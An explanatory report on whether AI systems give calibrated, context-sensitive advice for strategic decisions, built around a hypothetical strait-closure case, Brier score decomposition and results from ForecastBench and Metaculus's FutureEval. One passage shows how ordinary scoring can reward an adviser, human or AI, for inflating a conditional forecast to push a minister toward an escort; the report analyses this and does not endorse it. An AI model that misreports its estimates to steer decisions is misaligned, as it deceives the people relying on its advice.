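# Calibration and Context-Sensitivity in AI Advice for Strategic Decisions

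## What does it mean for strategic advice to be calibrated and to fit its context?

Governments, armed forces and firms use language models to help prepare advice for their most senior people. A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write new text in response to a request. When asked for a brief, the model turns many sources, such as diplomatic cables, shipping data and news reports, into a short document with judgments, forecasts and options. Engineers usually run the model inside a scaffold, a program that gives it search, tools, steps to follow and ways to combine several answers.

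Someone who acts on strategic advice needs its confidence to be warranted. Advice is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 70% of the events it gives a 70% probability should occur. The advice also needs to fit the reader's situation, which means it should change when an important fact changes but not when a trivial one does.

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study for British intelligence bodies, defines strategic decisions as those with a significant impact on national security. They typically affect the public's safety and prosperity or the country's standing. The decision-makers are the ministers and senior officials who materially influence the result. Boards of large firms face similar choices, and there has long been demand for forecasts to support such decisions. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts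 with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) lists official programmes in the United Kingdom and the United States that collect probability forecasts of world events from people.

### The strait and the fuel stockpile

A hypothetical country imports most of its fuel through a narrow strait, and a hostile neighbour holds one shore. A minister asks an AI system whether the neighbour will close the strait within six months and how much fuel the government should stockpile. The system returns a brief with a 30% probability of closure, a page on the neighbour's motives, and three options: thirty, sixty or ninety days of extra supply.

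Even the word "close" needs defining, as the real Strait of Hormuz shows. *Strait of Hormuz* (Strategic Energy Map, 2026), a page on an online tracker, described the strait in October 2026 as effectively closed to normal traffic since 28 February. Tracked tanker movements in the week to 11 October were 99% below their earlier average. Yet crude exports through the strait in the week to 7 October were only about 40% below the pre-war level, partly because many tankers were sailing with their transponders off. A month later, *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles* (Schuler, 2026) reported that vessel traffic was still roughly 65% below its pre-conflict level while the oil market was starting to recover. Someone who had forecast a closure could therefore defend the forecast more easily with ship counts than with export volumes.

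Professional analysts have the same problem. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, followed up about six years of forecasts from a Canadian strategic intelligence unit. About a fifth of the numeric forecasts had ambiguous outcomes, usually because the analysts had not defined the event precisely enough. The minister in the invented case is buying fuel, so a sensible definition is that the strait is closed if less than a fifth of last year's fuel volume passes through it for fourteen days in a row.

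### From evidence to decision

The brief passes through five stages on its way to the minister's decision: evidence, internal estimate, wording, the reader's understanding and the decision itself.

When the system first gathers evidence, it may miss the one port notice that matters, or count a rumour that ten outlets repeated as ten separate reports. Hughes and colleagues warn that automated sifting can narrow a search to familiar material, and that errors can accumulate when one model works on another's output.

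The model then forms an internal estimate from the evidence. This is the probability that its processing supports, whether or not it states a number. The estimate can be too high or too low even when the evidence is complete, and it can vary between two runs on the same documents.

Estimative language consists of words that express a probability, such as "likely" or "almost certain". An estimate of 30% might be written as "unlikely" or as "a realistic possibility", which give different impressions. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how language models put likelihoods into words, found that the models generally chose words consistently but were miscalibrated. A model scores better on the study's measure of calibration if it changes the word when the numbers behind it change.

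The minister reads the word and turns it into a probability. Busy readers don't usually question a rating. Hughes and colleagues found that British practice expects senior readers to take confidence ratings at face value, and one official told them that a report requiring skill and interpretation from its reader "has gone wrong". If the minister takes "unlikely" to mean one chance in ten, the minister underestimates the danger by two thirds, even though the model's estimate contained no error.

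The minister may understand an estimate correctly and still not change the decision. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* cites Borer, Twining and Burkett, who hold that American intelligence gave unambiguous warning of the Korean War, the Tet Offensive and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Presidents and defence leaders were pursuing other policies and largely failed to recognise the warnings. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the binary*, therefore grades a warning separately on its analysis, its communication and its reception by decision-makers. If the whole warning is simply judged a "failure", reformers may try to fix a part that worked.

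A claim that an AI adviser is calibrated has to specify the stage it applies to, because a system can give researchers well-calibrated numerical estimates and still leave readers of its advice with badly calibrated beliefs.

### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) describes a meteorologist who forecasts a 10% chance of rain every day in a region where it rains every tenth day. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use them to decide when to carry an umbrella, because they only repeat the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen in general. They lack resolution, the ability to separate events that happen from events that do not.

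The usual measure that takes in both qualities is the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For N forecasts with probabilities p and outcomes y:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

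The Brier score is a proper scoring rule: forecasters do best, in expectation, by stating what they believe. If someone believes the probability is b but states q, the expected penalty is b(1 − b) + (q − b)². The forecaster cannot change the first term, and stating q = b makes the second zero. Other plausible rules, such as the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, lack this property. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes 60% expects a penalty of 0.48 for saying 60% but only 0.40 for saying 100%, so it would train advisers, human or artificial, to exaggerate.

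Suppose now that the minister's system has answered twenty questions with known outcomes.

| Stated probability | Questions | Events that happened | Observed frequency | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64 = 2.80 |
| 20% | 10 | 2 | 20% | 2 × 0.64 + 8 × 0.04 = 1.60 |

The errors add up to 4.40, and dividing by twenty gives a Brier score of 0.22. On its own that figure is hard to read. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split it, and Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets out the result:

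Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability, despite its name, measures miscalibration, so zero is best. It is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the observed frequency. The gap is 0.2 for the first group of forecasts and zero for the second, so reliability is (0.04 + 0) / 2 = 0.02. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's observed frequency and the overall base rate. Eight of the twenty events happened, so the base rate is 40%. Both groups are 20 percentage points from it, so resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. Uncertainty depends only on the questions and equals the base rate times its complement, 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22.

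*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains how the same terms emerge from comparing three forecasters. The original system scores 0.22. If its 80% forecasts were corrected to 60%, the rate at which they came true, it would score 0.20, so miscalibration adds 0.02 to its score. A forecaster who says 40% every time scores 0.24, which is 0.04 worse than the corrected system because the constant forecast doesn't distinguish between cases. That forecaster is perfectly calibrated but gives the minister no information about whether this half-year is more dangerous than any other.

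Suppose extra fuel costs 100 million for each six-month period, and a closure without it costs 400 million. Buying then makes sense whenever the probability of closure exceeds 25%. Over twenty periods like those in the table, a minister who hears "40%" every time always buys and spends 2,000 million. A minister who follows the system buys ten times, has two closures without extra fuel, and pays 1,800 million. Overstating 60% as 80% doesn't change the decision, because both figures are above the threshold.

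If the price of fuel rises to 280 million, the threshold for buying becomes 70%. The system's inflated forecast of 80% now leads to ten purchases that the true probability of 60% would not justify. Following the system costs 3,600 million, against 3,200 million for the minister who hears "40%" and never buys. The forecasts and their Brier scores are the same as before. A better score therefore does not guarantee a better decision, and how much a given miscalibration matters depends on the threshold for the decision.

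One systematic error can also outweigh a forecaster's skill. Siegert constructs a forecaster who faces six equally common kinds of event, with true probabilities of 5%, 15% and so on up to 55%. The forecaster gives the correct probability for the first five but forecasts 100% for the last. The reliability penalty (about 0.034) exceeds the resolution (about 0.029), so the forecaster does worse than someone who always forecasts the 30% base rate.

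Real strategic forecasts can do far better than the worked example. Mandel and Barnes calculated a Brier score of 0.074 for 1,514 forecasts by Canadian analysts, with a reliability of 0.016, a resolution of 0.182 and an uncertainty of 0.240. The uncertainty is the same as in the table above, and nearly all of the analysts' advantage over the invented system comes from better resolution.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

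This arithmetic assumes that it makes sense to ask for a probability, and often it does. For example, storms sometimes delay tankers in the strait, but the port authority has decades of weather records and nobody disputes how a gale holds up a ship. This is ordinary risk, where the outcome is unknown but the parties can agree on what would cause it and roughly how likely it is.

A closure by the neighbour is different because it may involve deep uncertainty. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a page from the American policy research organisation RAND, defines this as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, the probabilities, or the value of the outcomes. Any one of the three is enough, and all three may be present in the strait case. One adviser thinks the neighbour uses threats to bargain and would never carry them out, while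 another thinks its navy has escaped political control, so they would draw opposite conclusions from the same naval exercise. The finance ministry worries about the cost of idle fuel, and the defence ministry worries about looking weak. The DMDU Society, an association of specialists in decisions under deep uncertainty, adds that these decisions often unfold over time, in interaction with the system the decision-maker is trying to influence.

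More data will not resolve all the uncertainty in a strategic decision. Elliott, in *Deploying AI in Uncertain Environments*, separates technical uncertainty, such as noisy or incomplete data, from social uncertainty, which arises from competing values, ambiguous rules and official discretion. Better satellite pictures might reduce uncertainty about the neighbour's minelayers, but they cannot settle how much a government should give up for a quieter winter.

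A language model can produce a figure even under deep uncertainty, and the "30%" in the minister's brief looks the same whether it rests on long records or a loose analogy. British intelligence analysts address this by rating their analytic confidence, which is the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment, separately from the likelihood of the event. Scoring is still possible under deep uncertainty, because it requires only a stated probability and an outcome. An adviser with a good record on contested questions has earned some trust, but it is harder to say whether that trust should extend to a new kind of crisis. The minister may do better with a plan that works across several possible futures than with one built on a best guess.

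### Context-sensitivity

Context-sensitivity means changing advice and confidence when a relevant fact changes, keeping them the same when an irrelevant fact changes, and noticing when needed facts are missing.

If the neighbour moves sea mines to a port beside the strait, the forecast probability of closure should rise. If engineers finish a pipeline that avoids the strait, that probability may hardly change, but the recommended stockpile should fall. Neither the forecast nor the recommendation should depend on the order in which the system received its documents, or on a hint in the question about which conclusion the minister would prefer. Nobody has told the system how much fuel the country already holds, so a recommendation of sixty extra days is a guess. The system should point out the gap or explain how its recommendation depends on the missing figure.

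Context-sensitivity overlaps with resolution, since a forecaster who ignores relevant facts cannot tell dangerous months from quiet ones. But resolution applies only to forecasts with known outcomes, while context-sensitivity also covers the advice. A tester can check it without waiting six months to see whether the strait closes, by changing one fact in the evidence and comparing the two briefs. The comparison cannot show whether a change was the right size. A jump from 30% to 90% over a routine exercise is a response to a relevant fact, but it is probably too large.

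Someone also has to decide which facts are relevant. The minister's political difficulties have no bearing on the neighbour's plans, but they may well affect which option is workable. Elliott describes a "stability dilemma" in public administration, where officials want a system to make repeatable decisions but also to allow for circumstances. In Elliott's preliminary tests on legal questions, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, occasionally gave different answers to the same prompt. This variation wasn't useful, because nothing in the case had changed.

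### Why strategy is a hard case

Weather forecasters become well calibrated because they make the same sort of forecast every day and learn the outcome the next morning, but strategic advisers rarely get either that repetition or such quick feedback.

Strategic questions have few close precedents, and some intelligence scholars conclude that scoring forecasts is pointless because every question is unique. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that the purpose is to evaluate the analyst, and that this is more necessary when questions are unique, because past frequencies could answer a recurring question without anyone's judgment. A record across many different questions can show whether to trust an adviser's "80%".

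That reply is persuasive about calibration, but pooling forecasts on different topics makes the scores harder to interpret. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that the standard split of the Brier score assumes repeated forecasts of one class of event. When the pool mixes coups, share prices and epidemics, the "base rate" loses its meaning because it depends on how the questions happen to be worded. In the worked example, reversing the wording of two questions whose answer was "no" (asking whether the strait will stay open, say, instead of whether it will close) would raise the base rate from 40% to 50% and the uncertainty term from 0.24 to 0.25, even though the events and the overall Brier score would be the same. Scores on easy and hard questions are also difficult to compare. The best possible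 forecaster of coin flips scores 0.25, while the best possible forecaster of whether the top card of a shuffled pack is an ace scores about 0.07.

Advisers are even harder to tell apart when the event is rare. If the strait closes in 2% of half-years, a careful adviser who always says 2% has an expected Brier score of 0.0196, while a complacent one who says it will never close has an expected score of 0.0200. Detecting such a small difference takes a very large number of outcomes, even though only the complacent adviser would leave the minister unprepared for a catastrophe.

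Those outcomes arrive slowly. Questions in the large American forecasting tournament that Martin analysed closed between 1 and 549 days after a forecast. A ministry that asked six-month questions one at a time would need ten years to collect the twenty results in the table, and by then it would have replaced the model many times.

Adversaries respond to what they see. A large purchase of fuel may persuade the neighbour that the government expects a fight, or that a closure would no longer hurt it much. Ikani notes that Israeli leaders received warning before the Yom Kippur War of 1973 but hesitated to mobilise, partly because doing so might encourage Egypt and Syria to prepare for war.

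The advice can also change the event it predicts. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this ruled out accurate economic forecasting, because any forecast with enough authority would change the behaviour it described. *Performative Prediction (2023)* describes the debate that followed, in which Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, showed in 1954 that a forecast can in principle match the outcome it causes.

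However, when a forecast affects the event it predicts, there may be no correct probability to give. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example about epidemics that is easily adapted to the strait. Suppose the government sends a naval escort only when the forecast probability of closure is above 50%, the escort always keeps the strait open, and without it the neighbour always closes the strait. No forecast can then be correct, because any forecast above 50% makes the true probability of closure zero and any other forecast makes it one. Ikani notes that, in practice, most successful warnings look like false alarms afterwards because someone acted on them.

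Calibration is a weaker requirement than correctness. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events (2025)* reports that forecasters can always find calibrated predictions, even of events that those predictions influence, but that such predictions are not always desirable. For example, an adviser who alternates between giving the strait a 49% and a 51% chance of closing would see it close half the time. Grouped as "about 50%", these forecasts would be very well calibrated, even though the adviser would be causing every closure.

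A better answer is a conditional forecast, the probability of one event given that another happens. "The neighbour will close the strait if you send no escort, but not if you send one" is correct whatever the minister does. Boeken and colleagues show that such forecasts work when the forecast influences the outcome only through the action it names, and no hidden factor drives both the action and the outcome. If the forecast leaked, the first condition would fail, since the neighbour might read it too.

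Ordinary scoring can reward an adviser for misreporting a conditional forecast. Suppose the true chance of closure is 50% without an escort and 10% with one. One adviser reports both figures honestly, the minister decides that the escort is too expensive, and the adviser's expected Brier score is 0.25. Another adviser inflates the first figure to 90%. The alarmed minister sends the escort, so only the honest 10% is scored, and the expected score improves to 0.09. The false figure goes unpenalized because nobody observes what would have happened without the escort. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary proper scoring rule removes this kind of problem in general. One of their remedies adds a proper score to a payment that depends on how well the choice turns out for the decision-maker.

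## How accurate and how well calibrated are AI forecasts of world events?

The most direct evidence comes from forecasting tournaments, where organisers ask people and AI systems questions before anyone knows the answers. By the summer of 2026, the leading AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within weeks or months. There is much less evidence on their calibration. A good tournament record gives the minister a reason to take a 30% forecast seriously, but it does not show that closures happen 30% of the time when the system gives that figure.

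### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of AI and human forecasts. Each fortnightly round has 500 yes-or-no questions, half of them "dataset questions" and half "market questions" (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*).

A program writes the dataset questions from templates, using regularly updated sources such as economic statistics, share prices and ACLED, a database of political violence. One example is whether the Philippines would have more riots over a given thirty days than its average for the past year. The market questions come from public forecasting platforms. One was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties between June and September 2025.

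On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays one dollar and costs 20 cents implies a probability of about 20%. Some of the platforms collect forecasts without any betting, but these forecasts are usually called "market prices" too. In ForecastBench's main competition, the institute shows entrants the market price, which is typically ten days old when the forecasts are due. Entrants may also use search, several models and any scaffold they like. A separate baseline leaderboard tracks models without tools or access to the market price.

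Forecasters who join in different months answer different questions, so their raw Brier scores are not comparable. The institute therefore adjusts for difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a reanalysis of ForecastBench's public data and code, sets out the arithmetic. For a market question, the institute subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's:

Adjusted score = (forecast − outcome)² − (market price − outcome)²

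Suppose the market gives the strait a 20% chance of closing and an AI system forecasts 30%. If the strait closes, the system's squared error is 0.49 and the market's is 0.64, so the adjusted score is 0.49 − 0.64 = −0.15. If the strait stays open, the score is 0.09 − 0.04 = +0.05. Lower is still better, and zero means the forecaster did as well as the market.

For dataset questions, which have no market price, the institute fits a statistical model that jointly estimates the difficulty of every question and the skill of every forecaster, using the overlaps between the sets of questions the forecasters answered. It then gives the two types of question equal weight. Since March 2026 it has published the result as a "Brier Index", which Epoch AI describes as a scale where 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess.

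The human forecasts in the comparison date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters (people with records among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments) answered one round of questions. By August 2026, according to Dominus, 521 of their dataset questions and 57 of their market questions had resolved. The two types count equally, so the 57 market questions determine half of the superforecasters' overall score.

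### The parity result of July 2026

In October 2025, the superforecasters were still more accurate than the best AI models. Bastani and colleagues reported a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The best models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. If that trend stayed linear, they would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

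The models reached parity slightly before that date. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. A system from Cassi AI ranked highest, and the others came from xAI and Google DeepMind.

The institute tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. For Cassi the p-value was 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's submissions and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. All are well above 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting the hypothesis of equal accuracy.

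A high p-value does not prove that two forecasters are equally accurate, because a noisy comparison can also produce one. The Forecasting Research Institute also cautioned that it had last collected superforecasts in 2024, and that its statistical comparison of those forecasts with current systems becomes less reliable with time. It added that rankings could shift as more questions resolved, and that the uncertainty ranges overlapped so much that the results supported parity better than AI superiority.

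AI performance also varied by question type. Seventeen AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary table of dataset questions, where looking up data and working out base rates helps most. On market questions, which more often require judgment about one-off events, Cassi's system became the first named AI entry to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would replace much of the statistical bridging with a current comparison. On 19 November, Alexander's (2026) survey of the field, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, still cited the July announcement as the evidence for parity on ForecastBench, so the new results were probably not out by then.

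### FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, directly compares people with automated forecasters, known as bots, in its FutureEval tournament series. Both groups answer the same questions in the same season. The people are ten "Pros", whom Metaculus chooses for their forecasting records and clear explanations.

For the spring 2026 season, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, and the Pros answered 99 of them. Metaculus gave the Pros three days for each question and let them see and discuss one another's forecasts. Bots could forecast only in the last hour and a half and could not see what the Pros had said. Metaculus formed the bot team from the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros had not answered, which avoids rewarding bots that were merely lucky on the comparison questions. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for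 yes-or-no questions.

The head-to-head score on a question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the probability the bot team gave to what happened and p is the probability the Pro team gave. Suppose the bots give the strait a 25% chance of closing and the Pros give it 30%. If it closes, the bots score 100 × ln(0.25/0.30), or about −18. If it stays open, they score 100 × ln(0.75/0.70), or about +7. An average score of zero means the teams did equally well.

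| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Significant Pro lead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | No (one-sided p = 0.247) |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6, inferred from the p-value | No (two-sided p = 0.935) |

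The bots did not visibly gain on the Pros during the first four seasons, but then nearly closed the gap within a year. If every question were yes-or-no, the score for the second quarter of 2025 would mean that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and the score for summer 2026 would mean about 0.25% less. Wilson stresses that the change between the two 2026 seasons was not statistically significant (p = 0.784) (*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). The sample is also too small to rule out a lead of several points for either side.

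*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the spring the Pros had the better forecast on 64% of questions, but the bots almost caught up overall because many of their wins were larger. The bots did better than the Pros on numerical questions and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones, though Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

The quality of the bots also varies greatly. According to Wilson, a team of all 274 bots in the summer season scored −12.08 against the Pros, while the ten best scored −0.26. In spring, Metaculus entered its own simple bots, which gave different models the same prompt and a news search. The best of these ranked 18th. A ministry that connects a well-known model to a search engine therefore cannot assume that its forecasts will be as accurate as those of the top ten. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT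 and Claude trail the specialised forecasting systems by about six months.

Bots also compete individually with people in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with about fifty questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported in July 2026 that people took the top two places in the spring Cup and a system from the company Preseen came third. On 20 August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported in September 2026 that an AI had won the Cup for the first time.

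A single win in a field of hundreds is weaker evidence than the team comparison. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) likens such results to exhibition matches, although he works with Preseen and has reason to welcome them. Rankings also depend on the contest. In the same summer that an AI won the Cup, four Pros finished above every bot in FutureEval's individual table.

### Are the people and the questions a fair test?

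In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the parity claim. Its main complaint is that the institute compares AI systems that keep improving with people who stopped forecasting in July 2024. Those people also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment points to randomised trials in which teams of forecasters did better than individuals.

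The frozen baseline can make superforecasters appear to get worse when they haven't. Dominus found that their index for market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although none of their forecasts had changed and their difficulty-adjusted score stayed at −0.0173. The institute calculates the index by adding a constant to the adjusted score. That constant reflects the average difficulty of the whole pool, so the index fell when the pool became harder.

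FutureEval addresses much of the complaint about the baseline. Its Pros are current competitors, they can discuss each question, and Metaculus scores them as a team. When Good Judgment published its reply in July 2026, it could cite the Pros' large leads in earlier seasons. But the spring and summer results, which Metaculus published in September and December, were both close to a tie. Neither test lets people revise a forecast over several months as events unfold, as Good Judgment's teams normally do, so humans may still have an advantage there.

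Another problem is the number of AI entries. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster who argued that, with enough attempts, some system would eventually beat the human score by chance. This is a fair concern about any single system at the top of a leaderboard. Chance explains less of FutureEval's result, because Metaculus picks the bot team on one set of questions and compares it with the Pros on another.

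Good Judgment also objects to the choice of questions. The institute's examples of market questions included whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Forecasters can use sports or climate databases to help answer these, so the market category is a less pure test of judgment than its description suggests. Some FutureEval questions are similar, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The series also covers geopolitics and elections, but Metaculus reports team scores by question format, not by subject. Humans and AI could therefore score about equally overall even if one clearly led on military questions.

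This objection limits the parity claim more than the age of the baseline does. New superforecasts can fix the baseline, but if the test has few questions like the minister's, it still won't show how well a system answers them.

### How much comes from the market price?

An AI system that sees a good forecast can repeat it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 did roughly this on ForecastBench's market questions. Its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt, and half of them were within half a percentage point of the price. This made it the best model on market questions at the time, ahead of several newer ones.

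Dominus used the public data to test whether any entry had forecast better than the market price. Of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Two seemed to beat the market before that correction, but Dominus calculates that about two of the ninety entries that were not clearly worse would do so by luck alone.

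Those two were Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median. Their uncorrected p-values are low, at 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters. Dominus argues that these figures deserve attention because other people had singled out both entries before the analysis began. That argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were always the human benchmark, but less convincing for Cassi, because the institute had singled out its system for ranking highly on much the same data.

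The test was also a little stricter than Dominus implies in writing that the 442 entries did worse than the price they were shown. Its adjusted scores use the price on the day forecasts were due, ten days after the one in the prompt. The later price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 across 3,175 questions, compared with 0.0843 for the earlier one. An entrant who copied the price in the prompt would therefore tend to score slightly below the market. Dominus also estimates what such an entrant would score on the published index. By this more lenient standard, 204 of 273 leaderboard entries, about three quarters, were at or below the copier's level.

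In an experiment within ForecastBench, the institute runs its own simple models twice on the same questions, once with the market price and once without it. By Dominus's calculation, they typically score 51.5 on the index without the price, barely better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9, so on average the models did worse than the best single piece of evidence they were given.

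The Forecasting Research Institute had already disclosed both the copying and the advantage of seeing the price, as Dominus acknowledges. The parity claim still holds after the reanalysis, because it compares AI systems with people who saw the same prices. One superforecaster wrote that a market price of 36% was "about right". A system can match the superforecasters even if neither adds much information beyond the market price.

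Copying a good market price is sensible when one exists, but a minister could read that price without an AI system. The harder case is a question that no market covers, such as whether the neighbour will close the strait under the ministry's own definition of closure. The score of 51.5 probably understates how well a current system could do on such questions, since the institute's simple models have no access to news. FutureEval is more encouraging because Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts and gives bots only a short time to answer, though a bot with a search tool may still find prices for similar questions elsewhere.

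According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times tried to separate AI judgment from market judgment by testing an AI forecasting system on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. The newspaper used controls to keep later information out and compared the system's forecasts with market prices and superforecasters' forecasts. The system did about as well as the market. In its reasoning for the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", and the newspaper concluded that the system could not yet tell when the market was wrong.

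Good Judgment reports that superforecasters consistently beat the market on Federal Reserve rate decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market's probability was in the low 90s and the AI system's at times fell below 90%. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, but the superforecasters gained little on that forecast, because a 92% forecast would have had a squared error of just 0.0064. A 100% forecast also carries a large penalty when it is wrong. The test covers few decisions, since the Federal Reserve normally sets rates only eight times a year, and Good Judgment's own product won the comparison. The report gives some support to the view that AI systems lean on markets, but little basis for estimating how much better the superforecasters were.

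### Calibration is a separate measurement

None of these results shows whether the forecasts are calibrated, because the Brier score and the logarithmic score that Metaculus uses both combine calibration with resolution. On ForecastBench's market questions, the superforecasters' raw Brier score was 0.083. A forecaster who said 71% before every event that happened and 29% before every event that did not would have almost the same Brier score, 0.084. That forecaster's resolution would be perfect, but the calibration would be terrible, because events forecast at 29% would never happen.

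A minister who buys fuel whenever the probability of closure exceeds 25% would buy it every time on this forecaster's advice. Someone who had seen the forecaster's record would know to treat 29% as "no" and would never buy needlessly. The minister could not detect this problem from the Brier score alone.

Researchers usually check calibration with a reliability diagram. As *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) explains, they sort forecasts into bands, such as 70% to 80%, and plot the average forecast in each band against how often the events happened. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error summarises the diagram as the average gap between forecast and frequency, ignoring direction. The minister's system in the earlier table had a gap of 20 percentage points for half of its forecasts and zero for the other half, so its error is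 0.10.

Few calibration diagrams appear to have been published for 2025 and 2026 systems on political or conflict questions. The institute's July announcement and Metaculus's spring analysis both focus on accuracy, and neither includes a calibration curve. The tournament results for the leading AI forecasters also do not include a reliability term like the one Mandel and Barnes calculated for Canadian analysts, so most of the available calibration measurements concern other tasks.

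*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tests models on four-option multiple-choice questions and has them give the probability that their chosen answer is right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was well calibrated, with a smoothed calibration error of 0.059, or an average gap of roughly six percentage points between stated confidence and accuracy. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an error of 0.115 despite a strong Brier score. For the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, stated confidence had almost no relationship with accuracy. A current model can therefore be well calibrated, at least on questions that already have answers, but a buyer cannot infer this from the developer's reputation or a good overall score.

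A leading model did much worse on a task that was closer to real forecasting because nobody knew the answers beforehand. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), the model estimated its chances of resolving 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, and then attempted them. Its average estimate was 62%, but it resolved nine, or 10%. It was overconfident in every range of estimates. For example, it resolved three of the eight conjectures to which it gave a chance between 80% and 89%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the score for answering 50% every time.

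When a conjecture the model resolved was compared with one it did not, the resolved one had the higher estimate about 71% of the time. A mathematician could still have used the estimates to decide what to try first, but not to predict how many attempts would succeed. Similarly, if a ministry used an AI system to rank twenty possible crises, the ranking might be sound even if all the probabilities were too high.

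The size of that error can't be assumed to apply to forecasts about the strait. The model was estimating its own ability, which is a different problem from judging a foreign navy's intentions, and it had no market price or record of similar attempts to anchor its estimate. Errors about world events may also run in other directions. An overconfident system gives probabilities too close to 0% or 100%, so it might put the risk of closure too low as easily as too high.

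The evidence on world events is mostly indirect. De Neufville writes from experience that forecasting agents are sometimes too confident in their reasoning. After the spring FutureEval season, Metaculus asked bot makers what others should learn from them, and a recurring answer was to guard against overconfidence. These are practitioners' impressions, not measurements, but they agree with each other and with the result from mathematics.

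*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), a study of how models reason about an unfolding conflict, cites 2025 work by Yuan and colleagues which found that models usually revise their forecasts too little, and inconsistently, when they get new evidence. If the neighbour moved mines to the coast, such a model might raise its forecast from 10% to 15% when the evidence justified 40%. Its forecasts would then be too low while the danger was growing and perhaps too high after it had passed. These errors could partly cancel out in an average over the whole period, even though the first could leave the country short of fuel.

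Forecasts may also be miscalibrated when a subject changes fast. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by the end of the year, and it did. One such surprise is weak evidence of miscalibration, because events with a 5% probability should happen one time in twenty. Repeated errors in the same direction are better evidence, though these all concern a single, unusual subject.

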